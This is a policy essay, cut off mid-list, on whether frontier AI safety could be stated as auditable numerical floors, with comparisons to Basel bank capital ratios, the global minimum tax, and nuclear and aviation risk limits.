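# Whether frontier AI safety can be stated as auditable floors like capital ratios

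## What a safety floor is and what makes it auditable

Bank regulators guard against bank failures by setting a minimum for capital, the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses. The international standard, the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, requires banks to hold total capital of at least 8.0% of their risk-weighted assets "at all times". Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other holdings, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. US federal regulations (eCFR) set the same 8% minimum for national banks. A bank can calculate from its books whether it complies, and a supervisor can repeat the calculation.

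AI regulation has no such sentence. There is no agreed figure, or even an agreed unit, to fill the blank in "a frontier model must be at least ___ safe". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The worry is that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or that its developer could lose control of it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules like those for cars, airplanes and drugs, with power to block or reverse any release that does not meet "high standards of safety". That phrase does not specify how high the standards should be or what scale to measure them on.

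### Why companies and states want a common minimum

Safety precautions slow a developer down and drive away some customers, because tests delay a release and a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones. A rival that takes fewer precautions gains that time and those customers, most easily when outsiders can't see the difference. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), companies' published limits are often impossible to compare or audit, so a developer can release a model quickly and widely while claiming much the same commitments as its competitors. The paper adds that once one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable limit, the others come under pressure to match it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise describes "fierce competition for market dominance" that sets short-term pressure against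 long-term safety.

Anthropic has already rewritten its promises on these grounds. Like most of its rivals, it has a safety framework, which is a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. Early versions bound the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company declines to commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

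Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The change is therefore evidence that a leading developer expects undercutting, which is weaker than evidence that it has happened. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise. Still, people with no stake in the companies accept the premise. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and Karpf agreed ("Yes, absolutely") in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf disagreed with him about who should write the rules, given that Amodei's company was winning that race.

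States face the same problem among themselves, and they acted on it in banking. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* recounts that in the early 1980s supervisors saw capital ratios at the main international banks deteriorate as the Latin American debt crisis raised the risks. A country that tightened its rules alone would have put its own banks at a competitive disadvantage. The Basel Committee's 1988 accord introduced the 8% minimum. Its stated aims were to make the banking system sounder and to reduce "competitive inequality among international banks".

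Some fear that AI developers will likewise move to whichever country has the lightest rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested attaching the rules to the models that people in a country may use, since few customers would move abroad to use a different one. In its policy, Anthropic also asks governments to harmonize their standards of evidence, because two countries can adopt the same wording but accept very different proof.

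### Floors, triggers and ceilings

A floor is a minimum that a regulated firm must meet at all times. The Basel standard requires a bank's total capital to be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, so a bank at 7.9% is in breach, however prudent its managers are, and a bank at 12% complies. Countries that belong to the Basel Committee may set stricter requirements than the standard. A floor is useful partly because it prevents undercutting while leaving everyone free to do more.

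A trigger is a value that brings duties into force once a firm crosses it, but it does not measure safety. Similarly, the income at which a person must file a tax return does not determine how much tax is due. AI law has several triggers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which set reporting thresholds at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training. A developer that exceeded that figure had to report to the government, but the threshold was not a pass-or-fail safety test. Two models trained with exactly 10^26 operations could differ completely in how much harm they make possible.

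Much writing on AI blurs this distinction, usually by calling both things "thresholds" and sometimes by calling a trigger a floor. Anterola and colleagues propose what they call a minimum floor for cyber risk, based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model triggers enhanced safeguards if it completes the entire attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). They describe the rule as a "minimum tripwire" and say that it does not decide whether a company may release the model. The rule is a minimum for companies' triggers, since it sets the latest point at which a developer must start taking extra care. To be a floor on safety, it would also have to specify how well the safeguards must work.

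A floor on safety is the same rule as a ceiling on risk, which is a maximum that a firm must not exceed. For example, requiring a bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets is the same as limiting those assets to 12.5 times its capital. A legislator who cannot say how safe a model must be may instead try to specify the most harm it may be expected to cause. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the leading developers adopted in 2024, take this approach by asking each company to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would, without adequate mitigation, be "deemed intolerable".

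A ceiling is equivalent to a safety floor only when it limits risk itself. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation with "speed limits" on AI systems that improve their successors. These limits cap an activity, so they work as a safety floor only to the extent that danger rises and falls with that activity. In American debates, "floor" and "ceiling" can also describe how federal law constrains state law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, uses "a federal floor, not a ceiling" to mean a national law that states may go beyond, whatever that law requires.

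Nobody can directly measure the chance that a given model will help kill a thousand people next year, so regulators have to use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in its place. The number of computing operations used to train a model is a proxy, and so are its scores on tests of dangerous skills. A bank's risk-weighted assets are also a proxy, since the weights stand in for losses that have not occurred.

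A requirement is auditable if competent outsiders can check it and would reach the same verdict from the same evidence. This is narrower than transparency. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, penalizes a developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. An auditor might well confirm that two companies had each followed their frameworks. But if one framework required much less than the other, both companies would still pass, and the audit would not have checked either against a common minimum. Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that no existing instrument enforces a shared floor across companies.

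### The 2023 proposal for minimum standards

Anderljung and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to write common minimum standards for frontier AI models. The 24 authors came from universities, research institutes, a law firm and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable models, trained on broad data, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". They saw three difficulties for a regulator: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop the misuse of a deployed model, and one company's capabilities spread to others within months or a few years. They thought self-regulation would probably not be enough, and they considered government licences for the riskiest activities.

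Their minimum had four parts. A developer should assess a model's risks, with tests of its dangerous capabilities and controllability. It should have outside experts examine the model. It should follow standard protocols that tie how the model is released to the assessed risk. After release, it should keep monitoring the model and revise the assessment when new information comes in.

None of the four includes a number. The protocols come closest to a floor, because they rule out deployment when a developer cannot mitigate severe risks "with sufficiently high confidence", but the paper gives no figure for that confidence. It also suggests that future standards might forbid large jumps in capability, expressed as a multiple of the computing power used for the largest model known to be safe, but gives no value for the multiple. The paper acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is not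 precise enough for regulatory use and that it is unclear where the line for sufficiently dangerous capabilities should fall. In a summary under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager added that readers had good reason to suspect that a paper with co-authors from the laboratories was biased toward the companies' interests.

The number of policies has since grown, but they still don't specify an auditable floor. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a developer should provide "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, but the company says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle the matter. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) goes further and drafts AI counterparts to the bank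 ratios, which are still only a proposal.

### Five questions for any candidate

Anderljung and colleagues blamed the gap on the state of testing. They wanted tests that, among other things, apply in the same way to every model, depend as little as possible on the tester's judgment, and strongly indicate whether a model has the dangerous capability. Their criteria, plus some from the banking experience, lead to five questions to ask about any proposed floor.

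1. Does it have a unit? Capital ratios come in percent, and a limit on harm could come in dollars or deaths per year. A "strong argument" has no unit. A reviewer can accept or reject it, but cannot say how far it falls short or whether a rival's argument is 10% weaker.

2. Would two measurers get the same number? Anthropic itself admits that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". Counting does not remove the problem. On the simulated network attack, an early report credited Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview with 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts, and a later evaluation with 6 in 10. With so few attempts chance alone can do a great deal: Anterola and colleagues calculate that a result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

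3. Can an outsider check it? Developers often rely on internal tests that nobody else can run. Even where a public test exists, it covers only the model. Whether the company's monitoring catches misuse, or whether its identity checks turn away impostors, are matters that an auditor can settle only with access to the company's own data.

4. Does a better number mean less harm? The page count of a safety report would do well on everything so far. It has a unit, any two people will agree on it, and a stranger can check it, but a longer report prevents nothing. A less silly case is a model's score on a test of hacking skill. The harm also depends on who can use the model and how. If a developer publishes the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, then anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and strip out its safeguards. The same model with the same score, open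 only to vetted customers, may do far less damage.

5. Does that link survive once developers aim at the number?

The last of these concerns Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measures once rewards depend on it. Suppose a telephone company notices that its best support staff finish calls quickly because they know the answers, so it starts paying a bonus for short calls. Staff learn to hang up on customers with difficult problems, and the average call gets shorter while the service gets worse. Short calls did go with good service before the bonus, but the bonus gave staff a reason to shorten calls without solving the customer's problem.

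Any floor gives developers a reason to game the measure, because missing the floor carries a penalty. A developer has little reason to manage a test score that researchers merely record, but a very strong one when a rule holds back a release until the score is good enough, and it may find the score easier to improve than the model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, has argued that the high cost of pausing development creates strong incentives for superficial compliance. A measure's good record as a predictor is therefore only partial evidence in its favor, since that record comes from the years before anyone had to meet a floor on it.

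## What capital ratios and effective tax rates measure

Banks in the main financial centers have had to meet a minimum capital ratio since the 1988 Basel accord, so regulators have decades of experience with a measure that banks have strong reasons to game. The first countries began charging the worldwide minimum tax on large companies only in 2024. Both floors set a legal minimum for a ratio, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to count in the numerator and denominator.

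### How the capital ratio works

A bank funds its loans and other assets mostly with borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. Capital is the rest of the funding, and most of it belongs to the owners. A bank with assets of 100 that owes 95 to depositors and lenders has capital of 5. If some borrowers default and the assets fall to 97, the bank still owes 95, so its capital falls to 2. A loss of more than 5 would leave it owing more than it owns. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that capital requirements make owners bear losses before the public safety net that protects depositors does.

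US rules weight the assets in the denominator of the capital ratio, counting government bonds at 0% of their value, most first mortgages at 50%, most loans to companies at 100%, and unsecured loans more than 90 days overdue at 150%. A bank with $100 of mortgages therefore counts $50, and at a minimum ratio of 8% it needs $4 of capital for them. It needs $8 for $100 of company loans and nothing for $100 of government bonds.

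Some kinds of capital absorb losses better than others, so the Basel standard sets two further minimums within the 8% for total capital. Common equity, which the bank never has to repay, must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. It consists mainly of ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept. Tier 1 capital, which is common equity plus instruments such as preferred shares with no repayment date, must be at least 6%. The rest of the 8% can be long-term debt whose holders are repaid only after depositors. The three minimums overlap, so a bank with 8% in common equity meets all of them.

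Basel also sets a separate minimum leverage ratio of 3%. This ratio divides Tier 1 capital by total exposure, which includes derivatives and some commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. It doesn't adjust for risk, so a government bond and an overdue loan of the same size count equally.

Banks are also expected to hold buffers above the minimums, which they may use up in bad times. The main buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets in common equity. A US bank that dips into it faces growing limits on dividends and share buybacks, and it may pay out nothing once 0.625% or less remains. Authorities can add another buffer when lending grows too fast and release it in a downturn. This is normally up to 2.5%, but they may set it higher. The largest international banks must hold a further 1% to 3.5% because their failure would do more damage.

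Supervisors can also impose add-ons on a single bank for risks that the standard calculation misses, such as lending too much to a few borrowers. Some add-ons are binding and public. Others are guidance, which euro-area supervisors publish only as averages for groups of banks. An outsider can check a bank against the 8% minimum more easily than against everything its supervisor expects of it.

### A denominator that banks help to calculate

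A bank can calculate its risk-weighted assets in two ways. Under the standardized approach, it looks up each weight in the rules. With its supervisor's approval, it can instead use an internal model, which uses the bank's own data to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. Models can capture differences that a table of weights misses. But a lower weight means a lower capital requirement, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimize the weights.

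Suppose a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5 has an average risk weight of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are 50 and its capital ratio is 10%. It then adopts a model that puts the average weight at 40%. Risk-weighted assets fall to 40 and the ratio rises to 12.5%, although the bank has the same loans and no new capital.

The bank can also use the improvement to grow. At a ratio of 10%, its capital of 5 now supports risk-weighted assets of 50, which at the new weight means total assets of 125. The bank borrows 25 more and lends it out. Its reported ratio returns to 10%, but a 4% fall in the value of its assets now wipes out its capital, where previously it took a 5% fall. Only the leverage ratio shows the change, falling from 5% to 4%.

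None of this proves that the model was wrong, since the old weight might have been too high. To find out how much banks' models differ, supervisors asked 32 major international banks to assess the same portfolios of borrowers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on how risky they were. For a bank with a benchmark capital ratio of 10%, these differences could move the reported ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, although most banks fell within a narrower range.

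Those outliers matter for a floor because two banks with the same portfolio and the same capital could report different ratios, one at 12% and the other at the 8% minimum. An auditor could confirm that both had followed their approved models and still not know which ratio was more accurate. A floor therefore requires the models to agree on the level, not only on the ranking.

The banks disagreed most about loans to governments and least about loans to companies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision suggests that scarce data may be part of the reason, because the borrowers in the test portfolios seldom default, which leaves few past losses for a model to learn from. It also examined the real portfolios of more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from broad differences in what the banks owned. Risk weights therefore contain information about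 risk, but also an error that differs from bank to bank.

There is evidence that the errors tend to favor the banks. The economists Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche studied banks that switched to internal models and found that reported riskiness fell after the switch. It fell most at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain from a lower figure.

The Basel Committee's main answer is the output floor, which requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standardized approach would give. If the example bank's standardized figure is 50, it must report at least 36.25. A model that produced a figure as low as 30 would raise the bank's capital ratio from 10% to 16.7% without the floor, but only to 13.8% with it. The model that produced 40 would be unaffected. The rule limits how much a bank can gain from its own estimates but still allows a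 substantial gain.

### One minimum and seven ways of measuring

Countries are still introducing the output floor, on different schedules. China applied the full 72.5% in January 2024, while euro area banks started at 50% in 2025 and will reach the full level in 2030. Canada stopped at 67.5%. In March 2026, US regulators proposed having no output floor and barring large banks from using internal models for credit risk.

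Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026) show how much difference such choices make in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*. They collected the requirements for 29 of these banks, in seven jurisdictions, by hand from annual reports and regulatory disclosures. At the end of 2025, the minimum was 8% everywhere, but the binding total, with buffers and add-ons, ranged from just under 12% to more than 16%.

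The table lists those totals beside the average bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets. Multiplying the two gives roughly how much capital a bank must hold for each 100 of assets.

| Jurisdiction | Required total capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Risk-weighted assets (% of total assets) | Capital required per 100 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16.2 | 26.2 | 4.3 |
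| Switzerland | 15.0 | 30.5 | 4.6 |
| European banking union | 14.7 | 28.0 | 4.1 |
| United States | 14.0 | 44.9 | 6.3 |
| China | 12.0 | 54.9 | 6.6 |
| Japan | 11.9 | 27.9 | 3.3 |
| Canada | 11.6 | 30.9 | 3.6 |

Judged by the ratio alone, Britain is about a third stricter than China. Per 100 of assets, its banks need about a third less capital. (Canada's figures leave out a non-binding buffer of 3.5%, which its supervisor expected banks to hold as well.)

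Part of the gap reflects real differences in risk. US banks, for example, tend to hold fewer residential mortgages and more wholesale loans than the others. But much of the gap seems to come from the method. Baudino and colleagues recalculated the figures for banks in the European banking union, Canada, Switzerland and Japan as if every bank used the standardized approach. The median share of risk-weighted assets rose from 28% to 44%, close to the 45% for US banks. They caution that the public data can't fully separate risk from method.

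Authorities also appear to compensate for low risk weights by requiring higher capital ratios. But across the 29 banks, differences in required ratios account for only about a fifth of the variation in risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets. Nearly four decades after the 1988 accord, comparing headline ratios still doesn't show whose rules are weaker.

### Whether the ratio predicts failure

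Capital ratios are supposed to be lower at banks that are closer to failing. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) tested this on about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Those banks' risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference that was very unlikely to be chance.

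The speech blames complexity. The 1988 accord ran to 30 pages and had five risk weights, so a person could calculate a bank's ratio with pen and paper. By 2012 a large bank needed several million calculations, and it typically based its credit models on 20 to 30 years of data, which cover barely one crisis. A model that complex, fitted to so little history, will tend to mistake chance patterns in the data for lasting ones. A simple rule has fewer ways to go wrong, although it ignores some useful information.

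The result reversed among 8,500 US banks, mostly small regional ones. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. One is that risk weights may work well enough for banks with simple loans. The other, an example of Goodhart's law, is that the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because US banks, unlike most others, already had to meet a minimum for it. That gave them a reason to hold more risky assets, which the leverage ratio doesn't penalize.

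In a 2021 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues looked for the same effect in 76 large banks. The risk-weighted ratio, which regulators had relied on before the crisis, was the worst predictor of failure, and the leverage ratio was the best single predictor. In North America, where the leverage ratio also had a legal minimum, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio did. They note that regional differences in risk could also explain this pattern. Their study is not fully independent of the 2012 speech, which used a similar set of banks and drew on early work by Sujit Kapadia, one of the study's co-authors.

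*Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) is a separate test of the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio, covering 417 failures of US commercial banks between 2008 and 2012. It used each bank's accounts from a year earlier to estimate its chance of failing, and allowed for factors such as bad loans, profits and local house prices. Both ratios predicted failure across all banks. Among the largest tenth, the leverage ratio predicted it better, and adding the risk-weighted ratio to a model that already included the leverage ratio did not improve the predictions. Among the smaller banks, adding the leverage ratio to the risk-weighted ratio did not improve the predictions.

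Yang also reports that a one-point rise in the leverage ratio cut a large bank's estimated risk of failure about twice as much as a one-point rise in the risk-weighted ratio. Risk-weighted assets at US banks were about two-thirds of total assets, so a point of the leverage ratio represents roughly one and a half times as much capital as a point of the risk-weighted ratio, and the comparison overstates the leverage ratio's advantage. The test with both ratios in the same model is better evidence.

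Hardly any of the 100 largest banks appear among the failures, because the government rescued the ones in trouble, so Yang's "large" banks are also mostly well below the size of those in the Bank of England studies. Every bank in the sample faced the US leverage requirement, which under Goodhart's law should have spoiled the leverage ratio as a predictor, yet it was still the better predictor for the larger banks. A legal minimum seems able to weaken a measure without making it useless. How much it weakens the measure depends on how easily banks can manipulate it, and risk weights give them far more opportunities to do so than a plain total of assets.

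Regulators should still keep the risk weights. Under a leverage ratio alone, a bank needs 3 of capital for every 100 of assets, whether those are government bonds or risky loans, and the loans pay more. Yang accepts that leverage ratios might push banks toward riskier, more profitable assets, and wants them used only as a supplement. Weights have a milder version of the same problem, since a bank can look for the riskiest asset within each category. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks bought highly rated mortgage securities before 2008 partly because they paid more than other assets with the same weight. The securities then lost far more than expected.

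In practice, regulators have required both ratios. The leverage ratio limits a bank that lowers its risk weights and expands, and the risk-weighted ratio limits a bank that swaps safe assets for risky ones. Buckmann and colleagues found support for this approach in their 76 banks. They combined the two ratios with a third, which measures how much of a bank's funding is stable, and predicted failure if a bank fell short on any of the three. When they set the rules to catch at least 80% of the failures, the combination raised fewer false alarms than any single ratio. It also allowed lower thresholds. To catch 85% of the failures, the leverage ratio needed a threshold of 5% on its own but only 4.15% in the combination.

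### Lehman's last ratio

Lehman Brothers' *Capital Adequacy Review*, an internal presentation dated September 11, 2008, put the investment bank's Tier 1 ratio at 11.2%, up from 10.7% a quarter earlier. That was nearly twice the 6% standard for a "well-capitalized" firm that Lehman had used in a draft the year before. Lehman's own measure of its leverage had also improved, from 12.1 times its equity to 10.1, but the bank filed for bankruptcy on September 15.

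Lehman reported these numbers itself, at a time when it badly needed to look strong. But outside experts couldn't agree on whether it was solvent either, according to the FCIC, the commission that investigated the crisis for Congress. The experts, from the largest commercial and investment banks, met on the Friday before the bankruptcy.

Capital is hard to measure accurately because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has overvalued its assets by 2%, its true capital is about 3 instead of 5, or 40% lower. A 2% error is easy to make when nobody is buying, as in September 2008. Lehman also depended on short-term loans that its lenders could refuse to renew. Neither a capital ratio nor a leverage ratio measures that danger, which is why the Basel rules now include separate requirements for cash and stable funding.

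### Why capital is more than an indicator

Despite these faults, a capital requirement makes a bank safer, while a better predictor might only describe how safe the bank is, as a credit rating does. If the example bank loses 3, its capital of 5 covers the loss whether the cause was a housing crash, a fraud or a fine, even if nobody foresaw the cause or estimated its probability.

The floor can therefore work fairly well even when risk is badly measured. Suppose a regulator gets every risk weight wrong, but its rule still forces a bank to raise its capital from 5 to 6 by selling new shares. The bank can now survive a loss of 6. If it had instead reached the same ratio by lowering its risk weights, it would be no safer. AI scores modelled on risk-weighted assets copy the ratio's denominator, the part that banks have found easiest to manipulate. These scores need some counterpart to capital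 before they can protect anyone.

Capital protects against losses only up to its own size, and only if it is really available. In 2008 investors lost confidence in several of the more elaborate instruments that had counted as capital, and later rules put much more weight on common equity. Capital can repay depositors and lenders, whose money is most of what a bank failure threatens, but it does not stop the bank from making bad loans.

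### The 15% minimum tax

The minimum tax has the same form. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. The OECD, the organization of mostly wealthy countries that led the negotiations, published model rules for the countries to adopt. The rules cover corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

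A group's effective tax rate in a country is the tax it bears on its profits there, divided by those profits. It can be very different from the rate in the tax code, because allowances and special regimes reduce what a company owes. Under the rules, profit is the figure in the group's financial accounts after a list of adjustments, and tax includes taxes on profits but not sales or payroll taxes.

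If the effective rate is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax. The top-up rate is the shortfall in percentage points, and it applies to the profit left after a deduction based on the group's payroll and physical assets in the country. A company with a large factory and many workers can therefore comply while paying less than 15% of its total profit.

A company's effective tax rate depends on how tax credits are classified. Suppose a company earns a profit of 100 and owes tax of 16, but the government grants it a research credit of 4, so it pays 12 on balance. If the credit counts as a reduction in tax, the effective rate is 12/100, or 12%. That is three points below the 15% minimum, so the company owes a top-up of 3, leaving aside the deduction for payroll and assets. If the credit counts as income, the tax stays at 16 and the profit rises to 104. The rate is then 16/104, or 15.4%, and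 the company owes no top-up.

The company has the same amount of money in both cases. Under the model rules, a credit generally counts as income if the company can receive it in cash, or something equivalent, within four years, on the reasoning that it is then much like a grant. The distinction is defensible, but it gives governments a way around the floor. A country that wants to keep subsidizing a company can rewrite its credit to pay out in cash, which raises the company's effective rate without anyone paying more tax, much as a bank can improve its capital ratio by changing a risk weight.

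Two auditors who apply the rules to this company should still reach the same answer. They may think the four-year test is arbitrary, but they can read the terms of the credit and see whether it passes. A tax rate is based on what a company has already earned and paid, while a capital ratio depends partly on losses that may or may not come. The 32 banks in the Basel exercise had a harder task than the auditors because they had to estimate the chance of events that had rarely happened.

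Countries now also negotiate what the agreed number means. In January 2026 the countries behind the minimum tax agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement that treats the US tax system as equivalent to their own. Other countries can no longer collect top-up tax on profits that a group with a US parent company earns outside their borders, but they can still charge their own minimum tax on what the group earns within them.

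The OECD's minimum tax rules calculate a group's effective rate separately for each country, while the US minimum tax on foreign profits largely pools them. If a group earns 100 in one country and pays 5 in tax, then earns 100 in another and pays 25, its pooled rate is 30/200, or 15%. Calculated separately, its rate in the first country is 5%, ten points below the 15% minimum. Governments accepted the US system because of its general design, and no US group has to show that it reaches 15% in every country.

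### The institutions behind the numbers

Both floors work, as far as they do, because they rest on conventions that governments have agreed on and institutions that took decades to build. They start from accounts that companies must keep under published standards and that professional auditors already check, so a tax inspector who disputes an effective tax rate can use an existing definition of profit.

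Reliable reporting alone took a long time to develop. Haldane and Madouros recount that US national banks began to file quarterly returns after 1863. From 1869 the authorities asked for the returns on surprise dates, because banks had been making their books look better for reporting dates they knew in advance. British bank returns had around 150 entries when they began in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012.

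Congress did not give US regulators explicit authority to enforce capital requirements until November 1983, after an appeals court held earlier that year that weak capital ratios alone did not justify an order against a bank. A 1991 law then tied specific consequences to specific ratios, to make regulators act before a weak bank lost more money. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bank whose total capital falls below 8% must now stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan within 45 days for restoring its capital. Below 6% it may have to sell new shares. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets or less, the authorities may take it over and sell or close it.

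The minimum tax relies on a different penalty. If a country taxes a multinational at less than 15%, another country where the group operates can generally collect the difference. A government that undercuts the floor gives up revenue to other countries without saving the company any tax. The January 2026 agreement exempted US groups from part of this mechanism.

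## Stating a floor as a maximum level of expected harm

The most direct floor on AI safety would cap harm itself. A law could forbid developers from releasing any model that adds more than a set number of deaths, or dollars of damage, per year. Since nobody knows in advance how much harm a model will cause, the cap would have to apply to expected harm, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. A 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion would count the same as a certain loss of $1 billion.

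Unlike an effective tax rate, expected harm depends on events that may never happen, so a sceptic can argue against the cap like this:

1. A floor needs a quantity with a unit.
2. The quantity that matters for AI is the chance of severe harm.
3. Nobody can estimate that chance closely enough for two parties to agree on it.
4. Therefore no regulator can enforce a floor on it.

A floor needs a unit, although other enforceable duties may not. Since 1974, British safety law has included a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a firm typically meets this duty once the cost of further precautions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Two chemical plants can comply at very different levels of risk, so the duty doesn't give them a common minimum. Many industries therefore combine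 it with a numerical limit that applies whatever the precautions cost.

### Choosing what to count

"The chance of severe harm" can mean several things, and which models pass depends on the meaning chosen. Expected harm treats a thousand accidents that each kill one person the same as one accident that kills a thousand. Many regulators instead set separate limits for the risk to any one person and the risk of an event that kills many. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the industry and country.

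A legislator also has to decide which harms to add together. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about as strict. A cap on everything AI adds to cybercrime would likewise have to be looser than a cap on ransomware alone.

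Choosing the point of comparison is harder. Cybercrime existed before AI, so it makes sense to count only the harm that a model adds. But suppose five companies have equally dangerous models ready to release. If each company measures the harm its model would add to a world that already has the other four, it will find almost none, and all five models will pass. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. A floor meant to prevent undercutting would need a fixed comparison, such as a world without AI.

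A law could settle all of this, much as the minimum tax rules define what counts as profit. The chance of severe harm is still the right thing to worry about, but no one can measure it without a definition of "severe harm".

### How nuclear power and aviation set their numbers

Two industries have quantified the risk of rare disasters for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that this is equivalent to once in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

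Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Large airplanes had suffered a serious accident about once per million flight-hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an airplane has about 100 possible failures that could bring it down, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

No manufacturer can test a new airplane for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers find out how often the parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 flight-hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation depends heavily on the systems being independent, since a single fire could destroy both.

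Nuclear engineers take the same approach to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. The US benchmark is at most one such accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which split a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. Although cores hardly ever melt, pumps, valves and emergency generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

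Such estimates can be wrong, but operating experience eventually provides a rough check. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five cores. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, more often than the US benchmark allows, although most of those reactors were never subject to it.

Nuclear regulators also use their numbers in different ways. British regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. US regulators use safety goals to help judge whether plants in general need new requirements, and each plant then has to follow any requirements that result.

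So the chance of a rare disaster can sometimes be estimated, but there are good reasons to doubt that this can be done for frontier AI. Engineers could list the parts of a reactor and the main ways each might fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that no such list can be made for frontier AI, because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses and attackers change tactics when a defense works.

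AI capabilities also tend to rise together, so multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps as if they were independent can understate the risk. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, and if the steps always succeed or fail together, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be linked in this way, and most current AI risk models treat every pair as independent.

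The estimates are also very hard to test. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and the floor is meant to prevent them.

### Six steps from a test score to a dollar figure

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the organization SaferAI, have developed a method for estimating the harm anyway. It has six steps:

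1. Choose the scenarios. The analysts combine types of attacker, target and method, then keep a few representative combinations. For cyberattacks they started with 560.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage per successful attack.
3. Estimate every parameter for a world without AI, using past incidents and statistics.
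4. Choose indicators of what a model can do. These are usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
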